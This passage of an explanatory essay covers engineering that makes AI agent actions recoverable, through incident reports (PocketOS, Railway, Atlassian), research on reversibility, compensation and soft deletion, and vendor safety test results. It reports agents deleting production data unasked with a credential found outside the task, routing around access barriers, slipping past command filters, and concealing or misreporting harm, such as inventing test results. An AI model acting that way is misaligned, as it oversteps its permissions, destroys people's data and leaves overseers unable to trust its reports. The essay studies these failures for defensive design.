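# Designing infrastructure so that no single AI action is unrecoverable

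## AI agents, destructive actions and lasting damage

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, step by step, with little human intervention. Companies use agents to write and test code, change databases, run cloud servers and move money. An agent can erase a disk with one command or delete a company's customer records with one request to a cloud provider. Engineers faced the same danger from tired administrators and faulty scripts long before agents, and they learned to build systems that limit the damage any single wrong action can do. They keep deleted data for a while before destroying it, delay dangerous commands, hold changes separately until someone has reviewed them, store copies out of the operator's reach, and restrict what any one operator can touch. These practices aim to make every action recoverable, which means that someone can undo its harm or make up for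 it, with effort and expense accepted beforehand, by means that survive the action.

The model inside an agent only produces text. A separate program, called a harness, gives the model a list of tools and carries out its requests. Each request, such as reading a file, running a command or deleting a storage volume, is known as a tool call. The harness returns the result to the model, which makes another call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run to hundreds of rounds on the user's machine, with the user's privileges.

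An agent also needs a credential to act on an outside service. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system what its holder may do. The service checks only the credential, not the reason for the request, so an agent with an administrator's token has an administrator's powers. Most software companies try to limit the danger by running at least two copies of their product. The production system serves real customers and holds their data. The test system, often called a staging environment, lets developers try out changes before customers see them. A mistake in the test system might waste an afternoon's work. However, the separation fails if a credential left in the test system also gives access to production.

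### The PocketOS deletion

This happened on Friday 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, responded a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Abdelwahab.

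The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the test system, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to clear the error by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To delete the volume, it needed a credential that Railway would accept, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

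Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete production storage. It was an account-wide token, the broadest kind Railway issues, and gave access to everything in the account. Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no way to limit a token's permissions, so every token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

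The agent then sent a single request containing the deletion command and the identifier of the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation, although the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have been delayed by 48 hours. Crane says the whole event took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not checked. Newspapers called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation, and that they tend to give answers that please the user. The explanation fits the facts, but it was reconstructed after the event and is weak evidence of what produced the command.

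The backups disappeared from view along with the volume. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so Crane assumed they were destroyed. He restored the service from the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether a deeper recovery was possible.

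Early reports of three months of lost data date from this moment, but on the Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". These statements all come from the two companies involved, but their agreement is some evidence of the recovery because they had been in open dispute days earlier.

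The backups appeared to be gone, but Railway keeps a second set of copies, which it calls disaster backups, at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had cascaded through Railway's records and made the backups "look unavailable" in the customer's interface. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which set of copies the engineers used. The AI Incident Database notes that Railway helped to recover the data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text, still lists "significant data loss".

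PocketOS was more lucky than well protected. Railway had made its off-site copies to guard against failed disks and wrecked buildings. The customer could not see them or start a restoration himself; he had to reach someone who could. The recovery came too late for the people at the rental counters on Saturday. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage that one action, fault or stolen credential can do. Here it included the production database and every recent copy that the owner knew about. A token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion or one recent backup outside the volume would have made the agent's wrong guess much less damaging.

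### How often the damage lasts

The best evidence on how destructive incidents involving AI agents usually end comes from Zhong and colleagues, computer scientists who also built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

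The researchers then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They analysed impact only for the first two groups, which held 207 reports. To label the full set, they first worked through 100 reports by hand and defined their categories from these. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and its labels for the first 100 were checked against the hand labels. The researchers also reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions.

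Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% described irreversible harm: 23% a total loss, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% a partial loss, such as work not yet saved to version control. In another 29%, the harm could be reversed with substantial effort, and in the remaining 31% it could be reversed easily. Overwriting was the most common operation (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the agent's project folder. Small mistakes caused some of the worst cases. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde is shorthand for that directory.

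Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the harm in time. A safeguard that keeps old data for two days doesn't help a user who discovers the loss in the third week. In the reports that made this clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did (the figures are rounded). Users could not rely on the agent to tell them. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results.

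These percentages come from published complaints, so they are weak evidence about agent mistakes in general. Somebody who repairs a file with one command has little reason to write about it, so the true share of permanent losses among all mistakes is probably well below 40%. The study probably undercounts losses that users never notice, because those users cannot report them. Zhong and colleagues explain that the cases in the 8% reached the public through security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials. The reports also do not show how many sessions went well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, but the products cannot be ranked by safety without knowing how much people used each one. The study does establish that permanent loss is common among the cases people report. It also found that failures of the harness, such as command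 filters that an agent could get around, contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to 80.

Incidents have continued since the study's last reports. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for anyone watching to save much. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work from it.

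### What developers measure

Developers now test for destructive behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. One set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has models work in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales software. The tests are deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, resources that resemble one another and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval.

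| Share of tests with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The newer model did much better than the older one and took no destructive actions in the tests. But even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the tests and disclosed data in 4.5%, and a backup cannot reverse a payment or make disclosed data secret again. Another OpenAI test resembles the PocketOS incident. It starts just after the model has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and records whether the model looks for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of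 runs at its highest reasoning setting and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the PocketOS incident also began with a problem that seemed minor, a credential mismatch in a test system.

Anthropic's documents similarly report rates that are low but not zero. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". In September it reported that certain unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and judged that they were aimed at finishing the user's task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, describes an earlier case in which a model went too far while trying to complete a task. It was supposed to end one particular evaluation but took down all evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

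OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The number of trials also matters, because *n* independent trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of three in a thousand. The trials must also resemble the situations that agents will meet at work, and no test had been written for a stray domain token in PocketOS's files.

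### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose that a model is much better than any of these figures, and that each of its actions has a probability *p* of causing a destructive error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at one million, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. A large company can quickly reach a million actions, which is ten thousand sessions of a hundred tool calls each. To bring the chance of any error below 1% over the same number of actions, *p* would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. By the rule above, confirming that rate by testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

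Real errors are not independent, because thousands of agents run on the same model and a message that confuses one is likely to confuse others. For a given average error rate, this correlation tends to produce longer periods without errors and more errors on bad days. The 63% figure therefore overstates the chance of any error occurring, but clustered errors are hardly better for the people who must restore the data.

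The expected damage depends on how often errors happen and how much each one destroys. OpenAI describes alignment, meaning the training of models to act as people intend, as its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as a further layer. Alignment aims to make errors less frequent. That may well be enough for small mistakes, because a company can restore an occasional file, but it is a poor sole defence for a company that one error could ruin. For such a company, limiting the damage from each error matters more. The limits are also easier to check, because an engineer can inspect what a token may delete and rehearse a restoration from backup, whereas a model's error rate in unfamiliar conditions can only be estimated. PocketOS had relied on measures to make errors less likely. Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration and had chosen what he considered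 the best model on sale.

Government agencies have reached a similar view. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", at least until security practices and standards mature.

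Several of their recommendations follow from this. Organisations should classify an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A human should approve any action where an error could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should have only the privileges their task requires and run in segmented environments that limit the damage a failure can do. The document is advice without legal force, and it is stronger on aims than on engineering. Its recommendation on rollback, for instance, is about returning a system to known-good agent behaviour, which is different from restoring a deleted database.

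The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible, but it would not have protected PocketOS, because the task was a routine one in a test system and the risk came from what the agent could reach from that system.

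## Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Before organisations can sort an agent's actions by reversibility, as the agencies advise, they need a test for it. The strictest test is mathematical. An action is reversible if some further action, its inverse, puts everything back exactly as it was. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write this for AI agents as

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id.

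Here exec(*a*) is the effect of action *a* on the world outside the agent, *a*⁻¹ is the inverse, ∘ means the effect on the right happens first, and id is the operation that changes nothing. Switching a setting on and then off satisfies the equation if the setting was off to begin with.

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) uses a simple model in which the world is a set of facts, each true or false, and an action adds some facts and removes others. An action is uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of further actions undoes it from every state in which it is possible. Switching on a setting that may already be on is not uniformly reversible, because switching it off afterwards would be wrong if it was on to begin with. A correct undo needs a record of the earlier value. Even in this simple model,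 deciding whether a fixed undo sequence of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Overwriting a file is a more serious example of the same problem. If an agent replaces the contents of two different files with the same text, no later operation can recover the original contents from the files themselves. Overwriting therefore has no inverse of its own, and it was the most common operation in the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. Saving a copy beforehand makes the action reversible. Much of recovery engineering consists of keeping information that an action would otherwise destroy.

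Real actions can also have more than one outcome, and undoing them has a cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, distinguish actions that might be undone from those that can certainly be undone within a budget. In their example, an agent shops online, and every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. The agent finds a suitable item and adds it to the cart. Either this works or the item has just sold out, and in both cases one step takes the agent back to where it was, so undoing the action costs at most 1.

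Once the agent has placed the order, it can get back to a full cart before the item ships by cancelling the order, searching again and adding the item again, at a cost of 3. After shipping, it must return the item first, and the cost rises to 12. But adding the item can fail each time, and every failure means another search. The agent will succeed eventually if it keeps trying, but the total cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may act by itself when the cost of undoing an action has a small guaranteed limit, while actions without an acceptable limit may need human approval. Their model has no probabilities, so it gives the worst-case and best-case costs but not the average.

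Some earlier researchers tried to teach agents this caution directly. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to do a task and, separately, to return to its starting state. The agent abandoned an action if it estimated that it probably couldn't return. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead penalised an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Unlike safeguards in the surrounding infrastructure, both methods rely on the agent to judge correctly what it can undo, and the PocketOS agent was wrong about what it was deleting.

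### Compensation and sagas

Restoration means returning the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. Where that is impossible, compensation may still work, meaning a further action that produces an acceptable substitute for the earlier state, such as refunding a mistaken charge. The point of no return is the moment after which neither restoration nor compensation is possible.

The idea of compensation comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. To guarantee this, a database usually locks everything the transaction touches until it finishes, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everybody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. They called the series a saga. The programmer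 also writes a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ for each step that the system might have to take back. The system then guarantees that it will run either the whole series or

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

In other words, if the saga has to stop after step *j*, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

"Sagas" gives the example of an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43, before the saga has to be abandoned. The compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 42. It must not restore the old figure of 40, because that would erase the other two bookings.

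Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give a criterion that explains why subtraction is right. They compare the result of compensation with what would have happened if the mistaken transaction had never run but the later ones had. Let *a* be the mistaken action, *b* somebody's later change and *c* the compensation. The ideal is

*c* ∘ *b* ∘ *a* = *b*.

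This holds if *c* undoes *a* and if *b* and *c* commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. Then *c* ∘ *b* ∘ *a* = *b* ∘ *c* ∘ *a* = *b*. For example, subtracting one reservation from a count commutes with other people's bookings, but setting the count to 40 does not.

Compensation often cannot fully undo a mistake because later events depended on it. Korth and colleagues describe a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have caused the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Whether the shop should cancel the order, and whether it should give a refund or store credit, depends on its policy. A person therefore has to decide what counts as acceptable compensation.

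Compensation can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem consider a bug in a compensating transaction that leaves the system unable to finish the saga or abandon it. They suggest supplying a second version written differently, or having a programmer fix the fault by hand, which they admit is inelegant. They also point out that the code for compensating transactions must survive a crash. An agent's undo script needs similar protection, because it is useless if the agent has deleted the folder containing it.

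Some actions cannot be compensated for, and Garcia-Molina and Salem give the firing of a missile as an example. They suggest that a company can compensate for a letter by sending a second one to explain it, and for a cheque by asking the bank to stop it. Stopping the cheque is the more complete remedy because no money moves, whereas the recipient of the first letter has still read it.

Zhai and colleagues apply this theory to agents. A harness can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier step, but this changes nothing outside the agent. Once an agent has sent an email, no better model or plan can unsend it. They conclude that only changes to the tools can reduce the problem, for instance adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. This conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful because it assigns the work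 to the people who build the tools. Much of that work remains. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

### Severity, permission and likelihood of error

Reversibility concerns only what people can restore or make up for after an action has succeeded. It is a poor guide to how much harm the action does. PocketOS got its database back, but by then the rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings. On the other hand, a birthday greeting sent to the wrong colleague is irreversible but harmless.

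Reversibility is also separate from permission. The token that the PocketOS agent found allowed it to delete the volume but did not affect whether anyone could restore the volume. Reversibility does not affect how often an agent makes mistakes either.

People easily confuse whether an action changes something important with whether it can be undone. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how software confirms destructive actions, human annotators checked 60 tools and disagreed on whether five were destructive. All five disagreements concerned actions that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A label that combines both properties leaves such cases to individual judgment.

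### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?* (17 November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | Name | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside has observed the change | Act, then notify |
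| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers access, credentials, availability and physical changes | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

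R1 requires exact restoration, which Waghmare and Sufi say depends on three conditions. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state, in a version history or a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must already be able to restore that state without anyone's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet the first condition, but it doesn't ensure the other two.

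The PocketOS deletion would have failed two of these requirements. A copy of the data existed, but Crane could not restore it himself, so the deletion was R3 at best. Outsiders had also acted on the changed state by the time customers came to collect their cars.

The class of a call depends on its arguments as well as on the tool. The same tool may be able to both read a database and erase it, so the scheme has rules that classify calls by their arguments. These rules have to be narrow, because a query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can also call a function that changes something. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. An unfamiliar tool counts as R4 until somebody has classified it.

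An organisation can lower some actions to R1 by first saving a copy of the current state. The classifier (the software that assigns the classes) requires confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. Without that confirmation, the action keeps its original class. The classifier does not make the copy or check that it is complete. A copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because deleting a sent message does not make its readers forget it.

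### What undo commands restore

Waghmare and Sufi used small, artificial examples to test several common ways of undoing an action. Their test program, rather than the classifier, made the copies and carried out the recoveries. They chose cases likely to expose weaknesses, so the results show how an undo can fail but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

They began with an agent's edit to a text file, testing four versions with different characters and line endings. When nobody had changed the file since the edit, putting back the saved copy restored it exactly every time. When they simulated a colleague later editing a separate paragraph, putting back the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions. A more cautious method restored the file only if it had not changed since the agent's edit. This kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to deal with.

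A three-way merge did better. It compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. In all four versions it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. Restoring the whole file again erased the later work. The theory of compensation predicts these results. Changes to separate paragraphs commute, so a program can remove one and keep the other, but two changes to the same line usually do not.

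The next tests used Git, which most developers use to track the history of their code. An agent saves a new version with a commit, and a command called a soft reset undoes the commit without changing the files, so the draft list of tools put commits in R1. For an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. It failed when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, because it did not bring back the small marker files that Git keeps during a merge. The code looked right, but Git no longer had a record of the unfinished merge, so a developer who committed again would lose the link between the two histories.

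Later work also caused trouble in Git. If another contributor had made a commit after the agent, a command to undo the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. A check that stopped the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

With SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and the test program then deleted it. This usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table used automatic numbering, SQLite also created an internal bookkeeping table, which remained, empty, after the deletion. The empty table is harmless, but deleting the new table then only compensates for the action and doesn't fully restore the database, so the action belongs in R2.

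In another, more worrying SQLite test, someone added a row to the new table before the test program deleted the table. The row disappeared too, and the database then matched its original state exactly. A check that compared only the states before and after would have recorded a perfect recovery, even though somebody's data was gone. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that a test of recovery should measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether legitimate later work is still there.

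In another test, an agent changed a value in an existing row of a SQLite database. SQLite's ROLLBACK command couldn't undo the change, because it had already been committed by the time the tool returned its result. Restoring the old value from a saved copy worked, as long as the test program first checked that the row still held the agent's value. Otherwise, it left the row alone to avoid overwriting a later change.

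The last tests concerned text that a user has typed into a web page but not sent. An agent closes the tab, and someone tries to recover the text by reopening the address or restoring the closed tab. The table below gives the results for five ways a page might handle the text.

| How the page handles the text | Address opened again, all browsers | Tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Tab restored, Safari |
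|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box, saved for the browser session | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box, saved on the computer at every keystroke | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Closing a tab was fully reversible in some combinations and not in others, so no single label for "close tab" can be right. Waghmare and Sufi controlled the browsers by different methods, so the results do not prove that Safari itself is worse. "Lost" here means that these two methods failed to recover the text, though a specialist might still be able to.

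In nearly all these cases an undo command existed and ran without an error, so having such a command proves little about whether an action can be undone. A claim that an action is restorable has to specify which data it covers, where the old version is, who may write it back, under what conditions this works and what happens to changes made since. Two examples of a lost merge marker disprove the claim that a soft reset always restores a Git project, but they don't show how common the problem is. The later changes in these tests were all made one after another, and nobody tested what happens if a colleague saves a file during the recovery.

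An undo button can mislead users in the same way. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, the rollback window lists the steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

### How far labels agree

The classes are only useful if people apply them consistently. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 62% of the tools in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, chosen to include all five classes, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower.

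Agreement was much better at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Among tools that the draft put in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched. Among those in R1, R2 and R3, only 17 of 80 did, and just one of the 31 tools labelled restorable kept that label. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders would notice the change, and exact restoration depends on both.

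This was a weak test of the labels. The only reviewer, Sufi, is one of the two authors. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches, and some of the suggestions contained mistakes. The figure of 75 in 148 therefore doesn't measure the labels' error rate or how well two independent experts would agree. Still, the result doesn't support letting an agent act alone based on a draft R1 label.

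Tool developers can also supply labels through MCP, which lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and as confined to a closed system or open to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and could compare the result with the draft label for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and 13 of these differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into R2. The hints gave a higher class than the draft for 85 tools, which might lead to unnecessary requests for approval, and a lower class for 33. Ten tools labelled irreversible in the draft had hints marking them as read-only. Nobody has established which label is right in each case, but an agent that trusted a wrong read-only hint could cause permanent damage without asking for approval.

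Many tools have no useful hint. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools it examined. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a July census of 98,291 tools, of which only 12.9% were meaningfully labelled as destructive or not. The standard has cautious defaults, under which software should treat an unmarked tool as potentially destructive. According to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), not all software does so strictly, and a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so nobody should rely on a hint where they need a guarantee.

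One alternative is to derive the label from what the tool can do. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that write their own tools, each kind of effect has a fixed limit on how far it can be undone, and a tool takes the lowest limit among its effects. Developers may declare a tool harder to undo than this, but the system will not start if they declare it easier. This removes the need to trust the developer's description. The method is harder to apply to an outside service because the harness cannot monitor what happens after a request arrives.

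Labelling an action correctly does not settle what an agent should do about it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict rule that blocked any change for which a program could not find a good enough recovery plan. People wrote the rules about which actions undo which, and the program scored each plan by its weakest step. Six models were tested on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models did better on the airline tasks, but the best airline model fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks. Scores probably fell in part because customers often want things done that nobody can fully undo. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they cannot show whether the blocking was worth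 it.

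## Soft deletion

Soft deletion accepts a deletion request but postpones destroying the data, which is less disruptive than the blocking rule in the POLAR tests. The system marks the data as deleted, usually by writing a date into its record, and hides it from ordinary users and programs. It keeps the data for a set time, called the retention window, and then purges it, or permanently destroys it. Until the purge, an authorised person can restore everything by removing the mark.

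*Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes soft deletion at several levels. A Gmail user can retrieve a message from the trash folder for 30 days. If the user empties the trash, support staff can still restore the messages for a while, because Gmail has only marked them as deleted. A cloud provider can add a further level, which the chapter calls lazy deletion. When a customer's program deletes data, the program loses access immediately, but the provider keeps the data for up to a few weeks. Lazy deletion matters most with agents, because an agent with a user's privileges can empty the trash but cannot reach data that only the provider controls.

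Soft deletion differs from a backup, which is a second copy made at an earlier time. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that makes a copy every 24 hours, so a customer who restores one can lose up to a day's work. Soft deletion keeps the original, complete up to the moment of deletion, but it stays on the same disks, so a fire or a failed disk can still destroy it. Synchronised copies don't replace either method because, as Google points out, a mistaken deletion spreads to every copy.

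A confirmation prompt appears before the deletion and relies on the judgment of the person or agent requesting it, who usually believes at that moment that the deletion is right. The PocketOS agent had guessed that it was deleting something in the test system, so it might well have confirmed. Soft deletion allows someone else to correct the mistake later.

### Railway's two routes to deletion

Railway already had soft deletion when the agent erased PocketOS's volume. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes the process for volumes that customers delete through the dashboard. Railway first checks that the person is an administrator, and requires two-factor authentication if the account uses it. It then schedules the purge for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If an administrator cancels in time, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it disconnects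 the volume from its services and destroys the data on the disk.

Abdelwahab's published code also has a dangerous default. If a request does not ask for a delay, or lacks the user's name or the change's reference number, the program deletes the volume at once. It would be safer to reject an incomplete request or delay the deletion anyway. Abdelwahab does not connect this part of the code with any incident, but a missing value has caused serious damage elsewhere. An Australian pension fund lost its cloud systems in 2024 because a parameter was left blank (iTnews, *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*).

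Deletions through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, skipped the recovery window. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer lost a production database this way. In *Postgres volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), explains that a database would not start because two volumes occupied the same location. Antjanlaban deleted one through the API but picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The discussion ends without a recovery.

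So Railway's support staff knew about the gap before an agent deleted data through it. The first customer affected, antjanlaban, described the deletion as a personal mistake. The employee called that deletion permanent, yet Railway's engineers later recovered PocketOS's data after the same command. "Permanent" evidently meant that the customer could not undo the deletion. It is unknown whether the engineers could also have helped antjanlaban.

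Railway extended the window to the API within days of the PocketOS deletion and announced the change in May in *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups. On 5 May another customer accidentally deleted a production volume, and this time, according to *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway could point to a restoration link in the customer's email.

The window has still confused people. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* deleting a leftover volume through both the command line and the API. Both returned success messages, but the volume stayed in the list, so meirelon assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. The success message did not mention the 48 hours. The dashboard did not show the volume, because it displays volumes only beside the service they belong to. An agent that reads "deleted" and still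 sees the volume might also try again, or look for a stronger command.

Restoration can be just as obscure. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (anonymous, 2026), a customer tried to recover a database by reconnecting its volume to a service. The command appeared to work, but Railway freezes a volume during the soft-deletion window, and an administrator has to use the emailed link to restore it. The customer learned this too late and lost the data, which fortunately came from a development system. In *Volume restore button not working*, someone else had to try the link several times before it worked. These are individual complaints, so they show how recovery can go wrong but not how often it does.

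The wider lesson from Railway is that every route to deletion must pass through the same window. These routes include the dashboard, the API, the command line, maintenance scripts, automatic clean-up and the deletion of a whole project that contains the data. Agents mostly work through APIs and command lines, so a window that exists only in the dashboard covers the route they are least likely to use. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers writing deletion code without knowing the existing system well. The chapter recommends building soft deletion into the storage service itself, so that new code cannot easily bypass it.

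### Atlassian's permanent deletions

Atlassian, an Australian company that sells the project-tracking program Jira, had soft deletion too, but one of its scripts could switch it off. In April 2022 the company wanted to remove an old add-on from its customers' sites. A site is everything a customer has with Atlassian, including its products, data and user accounts. According to the company's review, Atlassian (2022), the team requesting the removal supplied the sites' ID numbers instead of the add-on's. The API accepted both kinds of ID and, without warning, deleted whatever they referred to.

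Several checks missed the mistake. Reviewers looked at which command the script called but did not check what the numbers referred to. A trial in the test system could not reveal the problem because the numbers did not exist there. A first run on 30 real sites went well because its list dated from before the mix-up. The next run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

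The script also ran in the wrong mode. iTnews, in *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, quotes the company's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, as saying it used the "wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". The script could either mark data for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete it permanently. According to a fuller quotation in TechRadar, the permanent mode existed for legal compliance.

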